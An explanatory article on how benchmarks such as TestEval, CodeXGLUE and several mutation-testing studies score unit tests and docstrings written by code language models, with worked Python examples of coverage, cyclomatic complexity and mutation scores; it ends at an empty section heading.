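# Benchmarks for unit tests and documentation written by code language models

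## What the benchmarks ask a model to write

Programmers write unit tests and documentation to accompany a program. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of the program, usually a single function, and checks that it behaves as it should. Documentation explains in ordinary language what the code does and how to use it. Both are slow to write, and *TestEval* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that writing test cases alone takes more than 15% of software development time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write both tests and documentation. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer.

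### One function, one test, one docstring

Suppose a cinema charges children under 12 half price. A Python function for this could be six lines long:

```python
def ticket_price(age, base):
    if age < 12:
        price = base / 2
    else:
        price = base
    return price
```

A unit test for it is shorter still:

```python
def test_child_pays_half():
    price = ticket_price(8, 10)
    assert price == 5
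```

The function is the code under test. The second line of the test calls the function on the input, an age of 8 and a full price of 10. The last line is the assertion, which compares the actual result with the expected one, 5. If the function returns anything else, the assertion fails and so does the test.

Most real tests need more preparation than this. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the manual for the popular Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and clean up. A test of `ticket_price` has nothing to arrange because the function takes two numbers, but a test of a function that looks up prices in a database needs a database in place first. In *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, one such check is called a test case and a collection of them is called a test suite.

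Testers call whatever determines the correct result an oracle. In most unit tests, the oracle is the expected value in the assertion, such as the 5 in the cinema example. It can also be looser, such as a rule that no ticket costs more than the full price. The literature review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) treats oracles as a harder problem than inputs, because an oracle has to capture what the designers intended and not merely what the code does. If a programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<` in the cinema's function, it would charge a twelve-year-old 5 instead of 10. Nothing in the code would look wrong, so only someone who knew the cinema's rule could write the assertion that catches the mistake.

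Documentation for a single function in Python usually takes the form of a docstring, a piece of text that stands as the first statement inside the function:

```python
"""Return the ticket price: half of base under age 12, otherwise base."""
```

*PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001) sets out the official rules for Python docstrings, though it describes them as "conventions, not laws". One line is enough for really obvious cases, and it should read as a command ("Return...") and end in a period. A fuller docstring summarizes the function's behaviour and covers, where they apply, its arguments, return value, side effects, the errors it can raise and any restrictions on when to call it. This leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether the docstring for `ticket_price` should mention that the function returns a half-price fare for an age of minus 3.

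### Why neither has a single right answer

A request to test `ticket_price` has many good answers, unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one answer that a grader can look up. The test could use an age of 3, 8 or 11. A pair of tests at 11 and 12 would be better than any of these alone, since they check where the discount stops. A test asserting that `ticket_price(8, 0)` equals 0 is correct but almost useless, because it passes whether or not the function applies a discount.

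Comparing a generated test with one that a developer wrote does not help much. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that the developer's test may itself be incomplete or redundant. They give the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the order of the result can execute every line of the function and still not detect that it changes the original list. Another test might require a particular order among tied items, which is not part of the requirement, and so reject a correct program. A grader has to penalize both kinds of error.

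Docstrings vary even more freely. "Children younger than twelve get 50% off; everyone else pays in full" shares hardly any words with the docstring above but means the same thing. Changing "under age 12" to "over age 12" in the original replaces only one word but makes the docstring wrong. The quality of a docstring also depends on who reads it. A programmer who wants to call the function needs to know what to pass in, while one who maintains it may care more about why the limit is 12.

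A computer can run tests but not docstrings, which makes tests easier to grade. Much of the difference between the two families of benchmarks follows from this.

### The parts of a benchmark

TestEval, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, asks a model to write tests for 210 Python programs that solve problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise their skills. They removed the comments from the programs, and removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions so that a model could not copy them as tests. The prompt contains the program and a description of what the function should do, and asks for a test method with a single input. In the simplest task, follow-up prompts ask for another test that differs from the earlier ones.

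The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts and any tools, runs the model's output and collects the results. Harnesses also apply small rules that results tables don't show. TestEval's harness, for example, discards anything the model wrote outside the test function and keeps only the first test if the model wrote several.

Before scoring, the harness checks whether the output is usable. Wang and colleagues check three things: whether the test is valid Python, whether it runs without crashing, and whether its assertion is correct. They keep tests with wrong assertions because those tests still execute the program, and their score depends on what a test executes. A benchmark that scores tests by the bugs they catch has to reject such tests, because a test with a wrong expected value fails on both correct and buggy code, so its failure doesn't indicate a bug.

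The last part is the score, which depends a good deal on which tests are counted. Liang and colleagues note that researchers may compute the compilation rate over everything the model wrote, but compute coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, over only the tests that passed the check. A model that writes many broken tests and a few excellent ones can then score very well on coverage. They therefore advise reporting how many tests the model attempted, how many ran and how many the harness kept.

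A documentation benchmark has the same parts, but with different emphasis. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses functions in six programming languages from public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model writes a short description of each function, and the reference answer is the first paragraph of the function's existing documentation. The benchmark predates the habit of putting instructions in a prompt, so it supplies roughly 908,000 training examples from which a model learns to turn code into descriptions. Lu and colleagues filtered these data, dropping examples whose code did not parse or whose documentation was very short, very long, not in English or cluttered with items such as web links. The model's output needs little checking, because a program can compare any string of words with a reference.

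### What the model sees, and what the test is for

Benchmarks for test generation differ in what they hand to the model, and three kinds of input dominate.

Test-writing benchmarks most often give the model the code under test. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reviewed earlier evaluations of language models as test writers and found that every one used the code under test as the main content of the prompt.

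A benchmark can also start from a bug report. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), the model receives a project's code and an issue (GitHub's term for a reported problem), and has to write a test that reproduces the problem. The test succeeds if it fails on the code before the developers' fix and passes afterwards.

A benchmark may give the model a specification, which states what the code is supposed to do. *TestExplora* (2026), which contains 2,389 tasks from 482 GitHub projects, gives the model documentation of the intended behaviour but no hint of where a bug might be.

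Benchmarks can combine these inputs, as TestEval does by supplying both the program and a description of its purpose. The source of a specification also matters. Liang and colleagues warn that a docstring written from buggy code is still derived from that code, even if the test-writing model sees only the docstring. For example, a model given the version of `ticket_price` with the mistyped `<=` may well document that children up to and including 12 pay half. A second model that follows this docstring would then write a test that confirms the mistake.

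One purpose of a test is to catch regressions, which are faults that later changes introduce into working code. A regression test records the code's current behaviour and fails if that behaviour changes. It is legitimate to run the function and record its output as the expected value, provided the function is correct. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java that predates language models, works on this assumption, and Zhao and colleagues trace the way researchers now evaluate language models back to such tools.

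The other purpose of a test is to expose an existing bug, so the test must fail on the code the model is given. A harness that keeps only passing tests suits regression testing but discards the tests that find bugs. *TestExplora* divides bug-finding into reproducing reported bugs and discovering unreported ones.

If a generator assumes that faulty code is correct, it can write tests that require the faulty behavior. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a language model write regression tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Such a test misses the bug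 now and will raise a false alarm when somebody fixes the code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

The experiment's design explains part of that gap. The model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, which works against tests that would have exposed a bug. But Charoosaei and colleagues took this procedure from existing regression-test generators, so those generators share the bias. Zhao and colleagues found only one earlier evaluation that considered whether the code given to the model might contain bugs, so most benchmark results can't be used to judge the problem.

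### What TestEval and CodeXGLUE cover

TestEval, one of the best-known benchmarks in the area, covers only tests. In its three tasks, a model writes tests that together execute as much of a program as possible, a test that reaches a particular line or branch (one outcome of a condition), and a test that follows a particular path through several conditions. It has no documentation task, and the natural-language descriptions in it are part of the input.

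CodeXGLUE is much broader, with ten tasks. Six are code-to-code tasks: finding duplicate code, detecting security defects, filling in a masked word, completing unfinished code, repairing bugs and translating between programming languages. Two connect text to code: searching for code that matches a query and generating code from a description. The other two concern documentation. Code summarization, described above, is writing a short description of a function. In documentation translation, a model translates existing software documentation between English and Latvian, Danish, Norwegian or Chinese, without having to work out what any code does.

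None of the ten tasks in the 2021 CodeXGLUE paper is unit-test generation. In the defect detection task, the model reads a C function and answers whether it is vulnerable, without writing a test. CodeXGLUE results are therefore no evidence about a model's ability to test software, and only one of the ten tasks is relevant to its ability to write documentation from code.

Researchers score generated tests and descriptions in several ways. For tests, they can measure how much of the program a suite executes, count how many planted faults it catches, or check whether it fails on code with a real bug and passes once the bug is fixed. They can also ask experienced developers to judge the tests, directly or through a rubric, a list of specific criteria that each test either meets or doesn't. For short descriptions of functions, the standard score has been BLEU, which counts the word sequences a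 description shares with a human-written reference. Alternatives include ratings by people and by other language models. For documentation of a whole repository, some newer benchmarks measure what a reader can do after reading it.

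## TestEval: scoring tests by the code they execute

A grader can learn something about a test without knowing the correct output, by recording which parts of the program the test executes. A test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs, so a suite that skips half the program will miss any faults in that half. TestEval's main scores all measure this coverage.

### Lines, branches and paths

The function below splits a restaurant bill evenly. It ignores a negative number of adults or children, on the assumption that somebody mistyped it.

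```python
def share(total, adults, children):
    people = 0
    if adults > 0:
        people += adults
    if children > 0:
        people += children
    return total / people
```

Line coverage is the percentage of lines that a suite executes. The call `share(60, 2, 3)` executes every line of the function, so it reaches 100%. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts the outcomes of conditions. The function has two conditions, each of which can be true or false, so there are four outcomes. The call above produces two of them, so its branch coverage is 50%. A suite with one test for `share(60, 2, 0)` and another for `share(60, 0, 3)` produces all four outcomes and reaches 100% on both measures.

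Those two calls return 30 and 20, which are the right answers, but the function has a bug. The call `share(60, 0, 0)` leaves `people` at 0, and the last line then divides by zero. This happens only if both conditions are false in the same run, and the suite made them false only in separate runs.

A path is the whole sequence of outcomes in one run. The function has four paths, one of which crashes, so a suite that covered all four would trigger the crash. To explain why TestEval includes paths, Wang and colleagues use a similar example, a division by zero that occurs only when a run skips two conditional blocks.

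Covering every path is rarely practical. Ten conditions in a row allow 1,024 paths, and a loop adds a path for each possible number of repetitions. For paths, TestEval therefore includes only the task of following a particular one, and doesn't score the share of all paths that a suite covers.

### From 3,123 programs to 210

If a program has no conditions, any test that runs to the end covers all of it, so Wang and colleagues needed programs with many conditions. They took the LeetCode problems that were public up to April 2024 and collected 3,123 Python solutions from a GitHub repository. They then filtered these by cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many decisions a program contains.

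To compute it, one draws the program as a control flow graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run together, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. The complexity is

V = e − n + p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate pieces in the graph, which is 1 for a single function. The graph for `share` has five nodes and six edges. In this version of the formula one also draws an edge from the end of the program back to its start, which makes seven, so V = 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. That is one more than the number of conditions, as it is for any simple function.

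Wang and colleagues kept only programs with a complexity of at least 10, which left 216 of the 3,123. They then removed similar problems with identical solutions, leaving 210 programs with an average complexity of 13.35. LeetCode rates nine of the problems as easy, 100 as medium and 101 as hard.

They also changed the layout of the programs, because line coverage depends on it. The `ticket_price` function from the cinema example could put its whole decision on one line:

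```python
price = base / 2 if age < 12 else base
```

Any test would execute that one-line conditional, but the original four-line version needs two tests to execute every line. Wang and colleagues expanded such one-line conditionals and joined long statements that programmers had broken over several lines, so that each line holds one statement and belongs to one branch.

For the tasks that specify a target, TestEval uses every `if`, `elif` and `else` branch, 983 in all, and the 1,312 lines inside them. It leaves out loops, which are usually easy to enter. To grade the branches by difficulty, the researchers had GPT-4 write a generator of random valid inputs for each problem, corrected the generators by hand, and ran 100 random inputs through each program. A branch is easy if at least 99% of the inputs reach it, medium if 40% to 99% do, and hard if fewer than 40% do. There are 498 easy branches,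 225 medium and 260 hard.

### Twenty tests for each program

In the overall coverage task, the model writes 20 tests for each program, one at a time, with follow-up prompts to cover different statements and branches. Overall coverage is the share of lines or branches that at least one test executes.

Wang and colleagues evaluated 17 models in 2024. They describe GPT-4o as the best, with 98.65% line coverage and 97.16% branch coverage, but in their results GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored slightly higher, at 98.76% and 97.58%. With coverage this close to 100%, the task could hardly distinguish between strong models even when it was new.

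Twenty tests is a generous number, and a model might need all of them or only three to reach its full coverage. To measure this, Wang and colleagues devised cov@k, the coverage that k of a model's tests achieve on average. The procedure for one program is as follows.

1. Run the model's tests and discard any that crash. Call the number left M.
2. If M is 0, the program scores 0.
3. Otherwise, divide the remaining tests at random into groups of k. The number of groups is M divided by k, rounded down, or 1 if M is smaller than k.
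4. Compute the coverage of each group and take the average.

The model's cov@k is the average of this figure over all 210 programs.

Suppose a model writes six tests for `share`, all of which run. Two use a party of adults and children, two use adults only, and two use children only. Setting k = 2 splits the tests at random into three pairs. One pair might contain both mixed-party tests, which cover two of the four branch outcomes, or 50%, while the other two pairs each contain an adults-only test and a children-only test, which together cover 100%. The branch cov@2 is then (50 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 83.3%. Another split could pair each test with its near-duplicate and give 50%. The random split can therefore change the score for one small function a lot, but it has much less effect on an average over 210 programs.

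In the same example, cov@1 is always 50% because every run produces exactly two outcomes. The rise from cov@1 to cov@2 therefore comes entirely from differences between tests, and Wang and colleagues use its size to measure diversity. On line coverage, Gemma-7b gained 9.67 points between k = 1 and k = 5, while StarCoder-2-Instruct gained 0.47. Wang and colleagues read StarCoder-2-Instruct's tests and found that it often repeated earlier ones despite the instruction to write something different.

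GPT-4o's line cov@1 was 90.23%, so an average single test executed about nine-tenths of a program's lines, leaving about a tenth for the other 19 tests to cover. That coverage is high for programs with this many conditions. Contest solutions often loop over a list, and one list with a few varied elements can exercise most of the loop's branches in a single run.

### Reaching a named line or branch

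Developers who look at a coverage report usually want a test for the code that is still uncovered, and TestEval's second task imitates this. The prompt contains the program with numbered lines and specifies a line or branch that the test must cover. The model gets one attempt for each target.

A typical test reaches many targets by accident, so a raw score is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compare it with a baseline score from the first test the model wrote in the overall task, where the prompt named no target. Liang and colleagues accordingly list whether the target was visible as something to check in a TestEval result.

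GPT-4o covered 80.87% of the target branches when the prompt named them and 68.26% when it did not. Most of the gain came from branches that random inputs seldom reach:

| Target branches | Number | Random inputs that reach them | GPT-4o, target withheld | GPT-4o, target named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 498 | 99% or more | 84.34% | 87.55% |
| Medium | 225 | 40% to 99% | 71.56% | 83.11% |
| Hard | 260 | under 40% | 34.62% | 66.15% |
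| All | 983 | | 68.26% | 80.87% |

GPT-4o nearly doubled the figure for hard branches, which is good evidence that it could work backwards from a condition to an input. Most of the other models could not do this reliably. On target lines, six of the 17 models did no better than their baselines, and another seven improved by less than five points.

At least 99% of random inputs reach each of the easy branches, but GPT-4o's tests missed about one in eight of these branches even with the target in the prompt. This is probably because the random generators draw on the whole range of inputs that LeetCode allows, which can include very long lists, while models tend to write short ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how a random input would score on the task as a whole. The thresholds imply that it would reach between 59% and 84% of the targets, so a random generator may not have been far behind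 the best model.

TestEval also tried a two-step prompt for the line task, in which the model first wrote out the conditions an input must satisfy to reach the line, and then wrote the test. This raised GPT-4o's score from 80.97% to 84.85% and Llama 3.1's from 56.49% to 64.48%, though two of the six models tested did slightly worse. The written conditions also made some failures easier to diagnose. In one case, GPT-4o correctly worked out that two neighbouring elements of a list had to be equal, but then wrote a list in which they were not.

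### Following a path

Wang and colleagues wanted target paths that some input can follow, so they ran the example inputs from LeetCode's problem descriptions and recorded each condition and loop executed. The full records were too long for the models of the time, so they sampled two stretches of five consecutive branches from each. Removing duplicates left about four target paths per program.

They give two scores. One is the share of target paths that the test follows completely. The other gives partial credit:

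similarity = (length of the longest unbroken stretch that both paths share) / (length of the target path)

For example, suppose the target steps are A, B, C, D, E and the test produces A, B, C, X, D, E. The longest unbroken stretch in common is A, B, C, so the similarity is 3/5, or 60%. D and E don't count because X separates them from A, B, C.

GPT-4o's tests completely followed 56.67% of the target paths, the highest score among models given a target, but its baseline tests, written without knowledge of the path, scored 58.43%. Its similarity score was 82.35%, against 81.06% for the baseline. None of the 17 models beat its own baseline by more than five points on complete paths.

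Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to understand execution paths. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the task is a poor test of it. A stretch of five branches is short enough for an ordinary run to contain it by chance, which is why the baselines are so high. The targets also come from LeetCode's published examples, so a model that writes an input resembling a familiar example may follow the path by chance. A model could therefore have a moderate ability to follow paths and still show no gain on this task.

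### Wrong assertions and crashing tests

In the overall task, only 52.99% of GPT-4o's tests had a correct assertion. GPT-4-turbo scored highest of any model, at 56.24%. Correct assertions are hard to write in these tests because the expected value is the answer to a contest problem, and the model had to work it out without running the program.

None of this affects coverage, because TestEval keeps tests with wrong assertions. This one expects 20 where the right answer is 30:

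```python
def test_two_adults():
    assert share(60, 2, 0) == 20
```

Python finishes running `share` before it makes the comparison, so the lines it executes count toward coverage even though the test then fails. GPT-4o's 98.65% therefore measures how well it chose inputs. A developer who added its 20 tests to a project would see nearly half of them fail even when the code was correct, and would have to check each time whether the test or the program was wrong.

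Jain, Roziere and Synnaeve object in *TestGenEval*, a benchmark built on large real projects, that coverage is easy to game because a test can call the code and then assert something that is always true, without checking the result. TestEval does report the share of correct assertions separately, but coverage alone does not distinguish such a test from a good one.

Wrong assertions also occur outside contest problems. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied generated tests for 1,595 Java functions and traced 15.6% of the test failures to incorrect assertions. They also found that the tests covered true and false values for more than 93% of the arguments where these applied, but negative values for only 23.8% and empty ones for 38.8%. Coverage can easily miss gaps like these. In the bill example, a test with minus 2 adults follows the same path as a test with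 0 adults, so it adds nothing to the score, even though it is the only one that checks how the function handles a typing error.

Before it computes coverage, the harness removes tests that crash but keeps tests with wrong assertions. Removing crashing tests is reasonable if the program is correct, because a crash then usually means that the model supplied an invalid input or wrote broken code. But the same rule would discard a test that calls `share(60, 0, 0)`, the only call in the example that exposes the bug. TestEval motivates its path task with a division by zero, but its harness cannot credit a test that causes one.

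Excluding tests that crash also inflates the scores of unreliable models, the danger that Liang and colleagues warn about. About half of CodeLlama-13b's tests ran, compared with 94.69% of Llama 3.1's, but CodeLlama-13b had the higher line cov@1 (80.49% to 74.42%) because its failed tests were left out of the average. It scored lower only on overall coverage (85.66% to 88.94%), where having fewer working tests is a disadvantage.

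### The case for contest problems

LeetCode solutions are short and self-contained, unlike most code that people test professionally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but give two arguments for using the solutions.

One reason TestEval gives for not using real projects is that models were not yet ready for them. It cites an earlier study in which only 42.1% of ChatGPT's tests for real code compiled and 24.8% ran successfully. If most tests don't run, a coverage score mainly measures whether they run. On TestEval, well over 90% of the tests from the GPT-4 models ran, so differences in coverage depended more on the choice of inputs. This argument was fair in 2024, but it weakens as models improve.

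The other argument for contest programs is that their control flow is more intricate, which makes them more useful for studying how models reason about branches and loops. TestEval's programs have an average complexity of 13.35, compared with 5.85 for the functions in CodaMOSA, a collection of real Python code.

Later evidence weakens this second argument. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,909 functions from public code, using TestEval's threshold of a complexity of at least 10. With five tests per function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B covered roughly 90% of the branches in TestEval programs with a complexity between 10 and 20, but 42.95% of those in the real functions in the same range.

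So the number of decisions in a program doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to test. Part of the gap may arise because models saw LeetCode problems and their solutions in training, since both are widely available online. Another part probably comes from the inputs. A LeetCode problem takes numbers, strings and lists, and its description states their limits, but a function from a real project may expect a table with particular column names, which a model that sees only the function has to infer.

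### Whether TestEval still separates models

Huang and colleagues also ran TestEval on 12 open models. Eight of them reached between 95% and 97.3% line coverage with five tests. The three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored 97.25%, 97.17% and 97.24%. The largest is more than four times the size of the smallest but scored no higher, so the benchmark measures little of what distinguishes them.

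The models did differ in how often their tests were correct. On the first test for each program, the three Qwen models were correct 52.38%, 70.00% and 77.62% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy of 91.79% on TestEval, but its table of results gives 57.74% for the first test and 51.93% over five, and the table is consistent with the individual models' scores.) The harness's output included this information, but the headline score didn't use it.

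These coverage figures are not comparable with those from 2024, although both papers call them coverage "@5". Huang and colleagues measure the first five tests that a model writes. Wang and colleagues measure random groups of five, drawn from whichever of a model's 20 tests ran. DeepSeek-Coder-33B appears in both papers, on the same 210 programs, and scores 95.75% in one and 90.30% in the other. That 5.45-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the strong models in either paper, though the change of definition may not explain all of it, because the limits on output length also differ.

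Coverage is still informative for weaker models. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B reached 74.78%, more than 22 points below Gemma-3-12B. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) uses TestEval's overall coverage task to evaluate a method that adjusts a model's internal activations to make its outputs more varied. On small models such as Qwen3-1.7B, the method produced clear gains in coverage over ordinary random sampling, so TestEval still works for comparing ways to get varied tests from a small model.

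Nobody appears to have published TestEval scores for the leading models of 2026. The overall task probably wouldn't separate them much, since GPT-4o already scored less than two points below the maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a similar ceiling on different code. It compared 40 combinations of model and prompt on whole Python classes, with GPT-5.2 among the models. Among the suites that ran, median line coverage was 100% for every combination, and the study calls coverage "uninformative for ranking configurations" on its data. Models still differed in how often their suites ran at all.

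Wenhan Wang, TestEval's first author, later developed a more useful version of the path task with other colleagues. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) judged the original five-step paths too short and incomplete for their purpose, and recorded complete ones from the same 210 programs. After they dropped paths of more than 1,000 statements, 509 remained, averaging 233 statements and 103 branch decisions each. The model is given the whole path, with the outcome of every condition and a count of loop repetitions, and has to find an input that reproduces it. The input counts as correct only if its path is identical to the target.

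An ordinary input is very unlikely to match a path of that length by luck, so scores vary widely between models. Gemma-3-12B solved 11.4% of the paths, GPT-4.1 solved 46.8% and o4-mini solved 65.6%. All five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat all nine others. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives some idea of how they do it. In one successful case, it counted a loop's repetitions to establish that the input list had six elements, collected the constraints on each element, tried values, and then simulated the program to check the result.

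The models relied heavily on the annotations. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the loop counts and the outcomes of conditions, leaving only the sequence of executed statements, o4-mini fell to 20.0% and every other model dropped below 25%. The next statement executed usually shows how a condition turned out, so most of the information was still there, but the models could not make much use of it. Even with the annotations, accuracy was mostly below 40% on paths with more than 50 branch decisions.

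This version does not measure complete tests, because the model supplies an input but no expected value. The score therefore excludes assertions, which GPT-4o got wrong almost half the time in 2024. This version is much better than the original at measuring whether a model can make a program reach a specified part of its code. The best scores come from models released in 2025, and it is unknown how much room is left for later models to improve.

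## Scoring tests by the planted faults they catch

Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the program is wrong. Coverage doesn't measure this, because a test suite can reach full coverage without a single useful assertion. A tool generates many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small fault each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the suite kills.

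### One condition and three mutants

This function checks whether somebody is old enough to vote:

```python
def can_vote(age):
    if age >= 18:
        return True
    return False
```

Suppose a suite's two tests assert that `can_vote(30)` is true and `can_vote(5)` is false. Together they execute every line and produce both outcomes of the condition, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. The table shows what the function returns after each of three changes a tool might make to the condition.

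| Condition | Age 30 | Age 5 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (original) | True | False | True |
| `age > 18` | True | False | False |
| `age < 18` | False | True | False |
| `age >= 19` | True | False | False |

The two tests kill only the mutant with `age < 18`, so the mutation score is one out of three, or 33%. A third test, asserting that an 18-year-old can vote, kills the other two mutants and raises the score to 100%. Coverage stays the same because the new test runs the same branch as the test at age 30.

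To kill one of these mutants, a test must execute the changed condition with an age for which the change alters the result, and then check that result. Coverage requires only that the test execute the condition. A test that called `can_vote(18)` and asserted nothing would kill none of the three.

The score also depends on which mutants the tool makes. The mutants `age > 18` and `age >= 19` behave identically for whole numbers, so the suite, which has no test at 18, misses both. If the tool had made only one of them, the same two tests would have scored 50%.

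### Mutants that no test can kill

A tool might also change the condition to `age > 17`. If ages are whole numbers, this mutant always gives the same answer as the original, so no test can kill it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant. With this one added, the improved suite kills three of four mutants and scores 75%, although no further test could raise the score. Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on the allowed inputs as well as the code. If the function also accepted fractions, this mutant would differ from the original by letting somebody aged 17.5 vote.

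No algorithm can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent, and published estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites 4% to 39%, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites 5% to 20%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the share as negligible and leaves equivalent mutants in the total.

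At the higher estimates, the choice matters a good deal. The strict definition is

mutation score = (mutants killed) / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

but many researchers divide by all mutants because they can't identify the equivalent ones. If 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills 72 scores 90% by the strict definition and 72% by the simpler one. This doesn't change the ranking of two suites on the same mutants, since both face the same 20. It can mislead anyone who compares scores across programs, or who treats 100% as the target.

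Language models can help find equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues compared 13 models with ten older methods on 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs, each made up of a program and a mutant. Small code models they trained on labelled pairs gave the best results, and models that were only prompted did worse. A benchmark can also avoid equivalent mutants by keeping a mutant only if an existing test kills it, since that test proves that the mutant behaves differently. The two newest benchmarks described below do this, so they cannot include any fault that the existing tests miss.

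### Faults made by rule and faults made by a model

Traditional tools such as PITest for Java and mutmut for Python make mutants by applying fixed rules, called mutation operators, wherever they fit. One operator replaces `>=` with `>`, another replaces a plus with a minus, and a third makes a function always return true. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but the rules are the same whatever the program is for.

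A language model can plant faults that depend on meaning. In an example from Wang, Deng and colleagues, the original code gets the number of rows in a dataset, and the model's mutant gets the number of columns. A programmer could easily make that mistake, but a rule that swaps operators would never produce it. The model's prompt included a similar real bug, because their method, SMART, searches a collection of 130,000 bugs for ones that resemble the code being mutated.

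The disadvantage is that some of the generated mutants are unusable. With LLMut, an earlier model-based method in the same comparison, about 11% of the mutants did not compile and about 13% were duplicates. Duplicates would count the same fault twice, so Wang, Deng and colleagues exclude them, along with the mutants that do not compile, before computing a score.

They also measured how closely mutants resemble real bugs, using the tests that fail on each:

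similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

If nine tests fail on a mutant, four fail on the real bug, and three fail on both, the similarity is 3/√(9 × 4), or 50%. Over 1,991 real Java bugs, similarity averaged 38.44% for SMART's mutants and 25.61% for LLMut's. SMART is a clear improvement, but its mutants still usually cause a rather different set of tests to fail than the real bug in the same code does.

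Model-made mutants can also be much harder to kill, especially if the model is shown the tests they have to survive. Kiele and colleagues gave five models short Python programming problems with correct solutions and asked for a subtle bug that would pass the existing tests but fail on other valid inputs. They then checked each bug against a much larger hidden test suite. On the HumanEval problems, 87.7% of the mutants passed the existing tests and failed a hidden one when the prompt included the existing tests, compared with 12.2% when it did not. The rate for mutmut's rule-made mutants was only 4.4%.

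The targeted mutants and the others failed similar shares of the hidden tests, so the targeted ones were no more obscure. The models had put them where the existing tests had gaps. The original tests killed at most 12.3% of these mutants. A low mutation score can come from well-aimed mutants as well as from weak tests, so this figure doesn't show that the tests would miss nearly nine in ten ordinary faults.

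### Full coverage and a 4% mutation score

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, report an extreme case of the gap between coverage and fault detection. Model-written tests for one Java function covered 100% of its lines and branches but killed only 4% of its mutants. Their abstract speaks of "some test suites", but the paper identifies a single function, out of 204 in the study. The averages are less dramatic, though they show the same gap:

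| Test generator | Programs | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | HumanEval-Java | 95.6% | 93.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3, ordinary prompt | HumanEval-Java | 96.2% | 92.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.3 with MutGen | HumanEval-Java | 98.3% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| EvoSuite | LeetCode-Java | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3, ordinary prompt | LeetCode-Java | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
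| Llama 3.3 with MutGen | LeetCode-Java | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

On the LeetCode programs, EvoSuite had the highest coverage of the three but the lowest mutation score, so ranking by coverage would have put the weakest suites first. The study excluded functions on which both EvoSuite and MutGen killed every mutant. Including them would narrow the gap somewhat, but their exclusion doesn't explain why the order reverses.

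Wang, Xu and colleagues devised MutGen to close the gap. It runs PITest, lists the surviving mutants in the prompt and asks the model for tests that kill them. In one example, a function checks dates and rejects any day below 1. A mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` for April and other 30-day months, so it wrongly rejects April 1. With an ordinary prompt, the model tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards but not day 1, the only value that kills the mutant, much like the missing test at 18 in the voting example. MutGen killed all of this function's mutants after two rounds of feedback, while the ordinary prompt stayed at 53% after four rounds.

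Even with feedback, the tests missed some kinds of faults more often than others. After four rounds on HumanEval-Java, MutGen's tests killed 97.5% of the mutants that reversed a condition, but only 69.2% of those that deleted a call to a method with no return value. Deleting such a call may not change what the function returns, so a test that checks only the returned value can miss the deletion.

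MutGen's scores are not comparable with those from a benchmark that hides its mutants, because PITest supplied both the mutants shown in the prompt and those used to score the tests. MutGen also repairs failing tests by replacing the expected value with the one the program returned. Like EvoSuite, it therefore assumes the original code is correct, as Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and a mutation score cannot reveal a mistake in that code.

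A year earlier, TestGenEval had measured mutation scores on large real projects. The benchmark contains 1,210 pairs of source and test files from 11 Python projects, and a model must read one source file and write a complete test file for it. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best, with 35.2% line coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model chooses tests that reveal faults. GPT-4o produced at least one passing test for only 64.0% of the files, and the passing tests left most lines unexecuted, so they could not have caught most of the mutants.

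### SWE-Mutation: faulty repairs of real bugs

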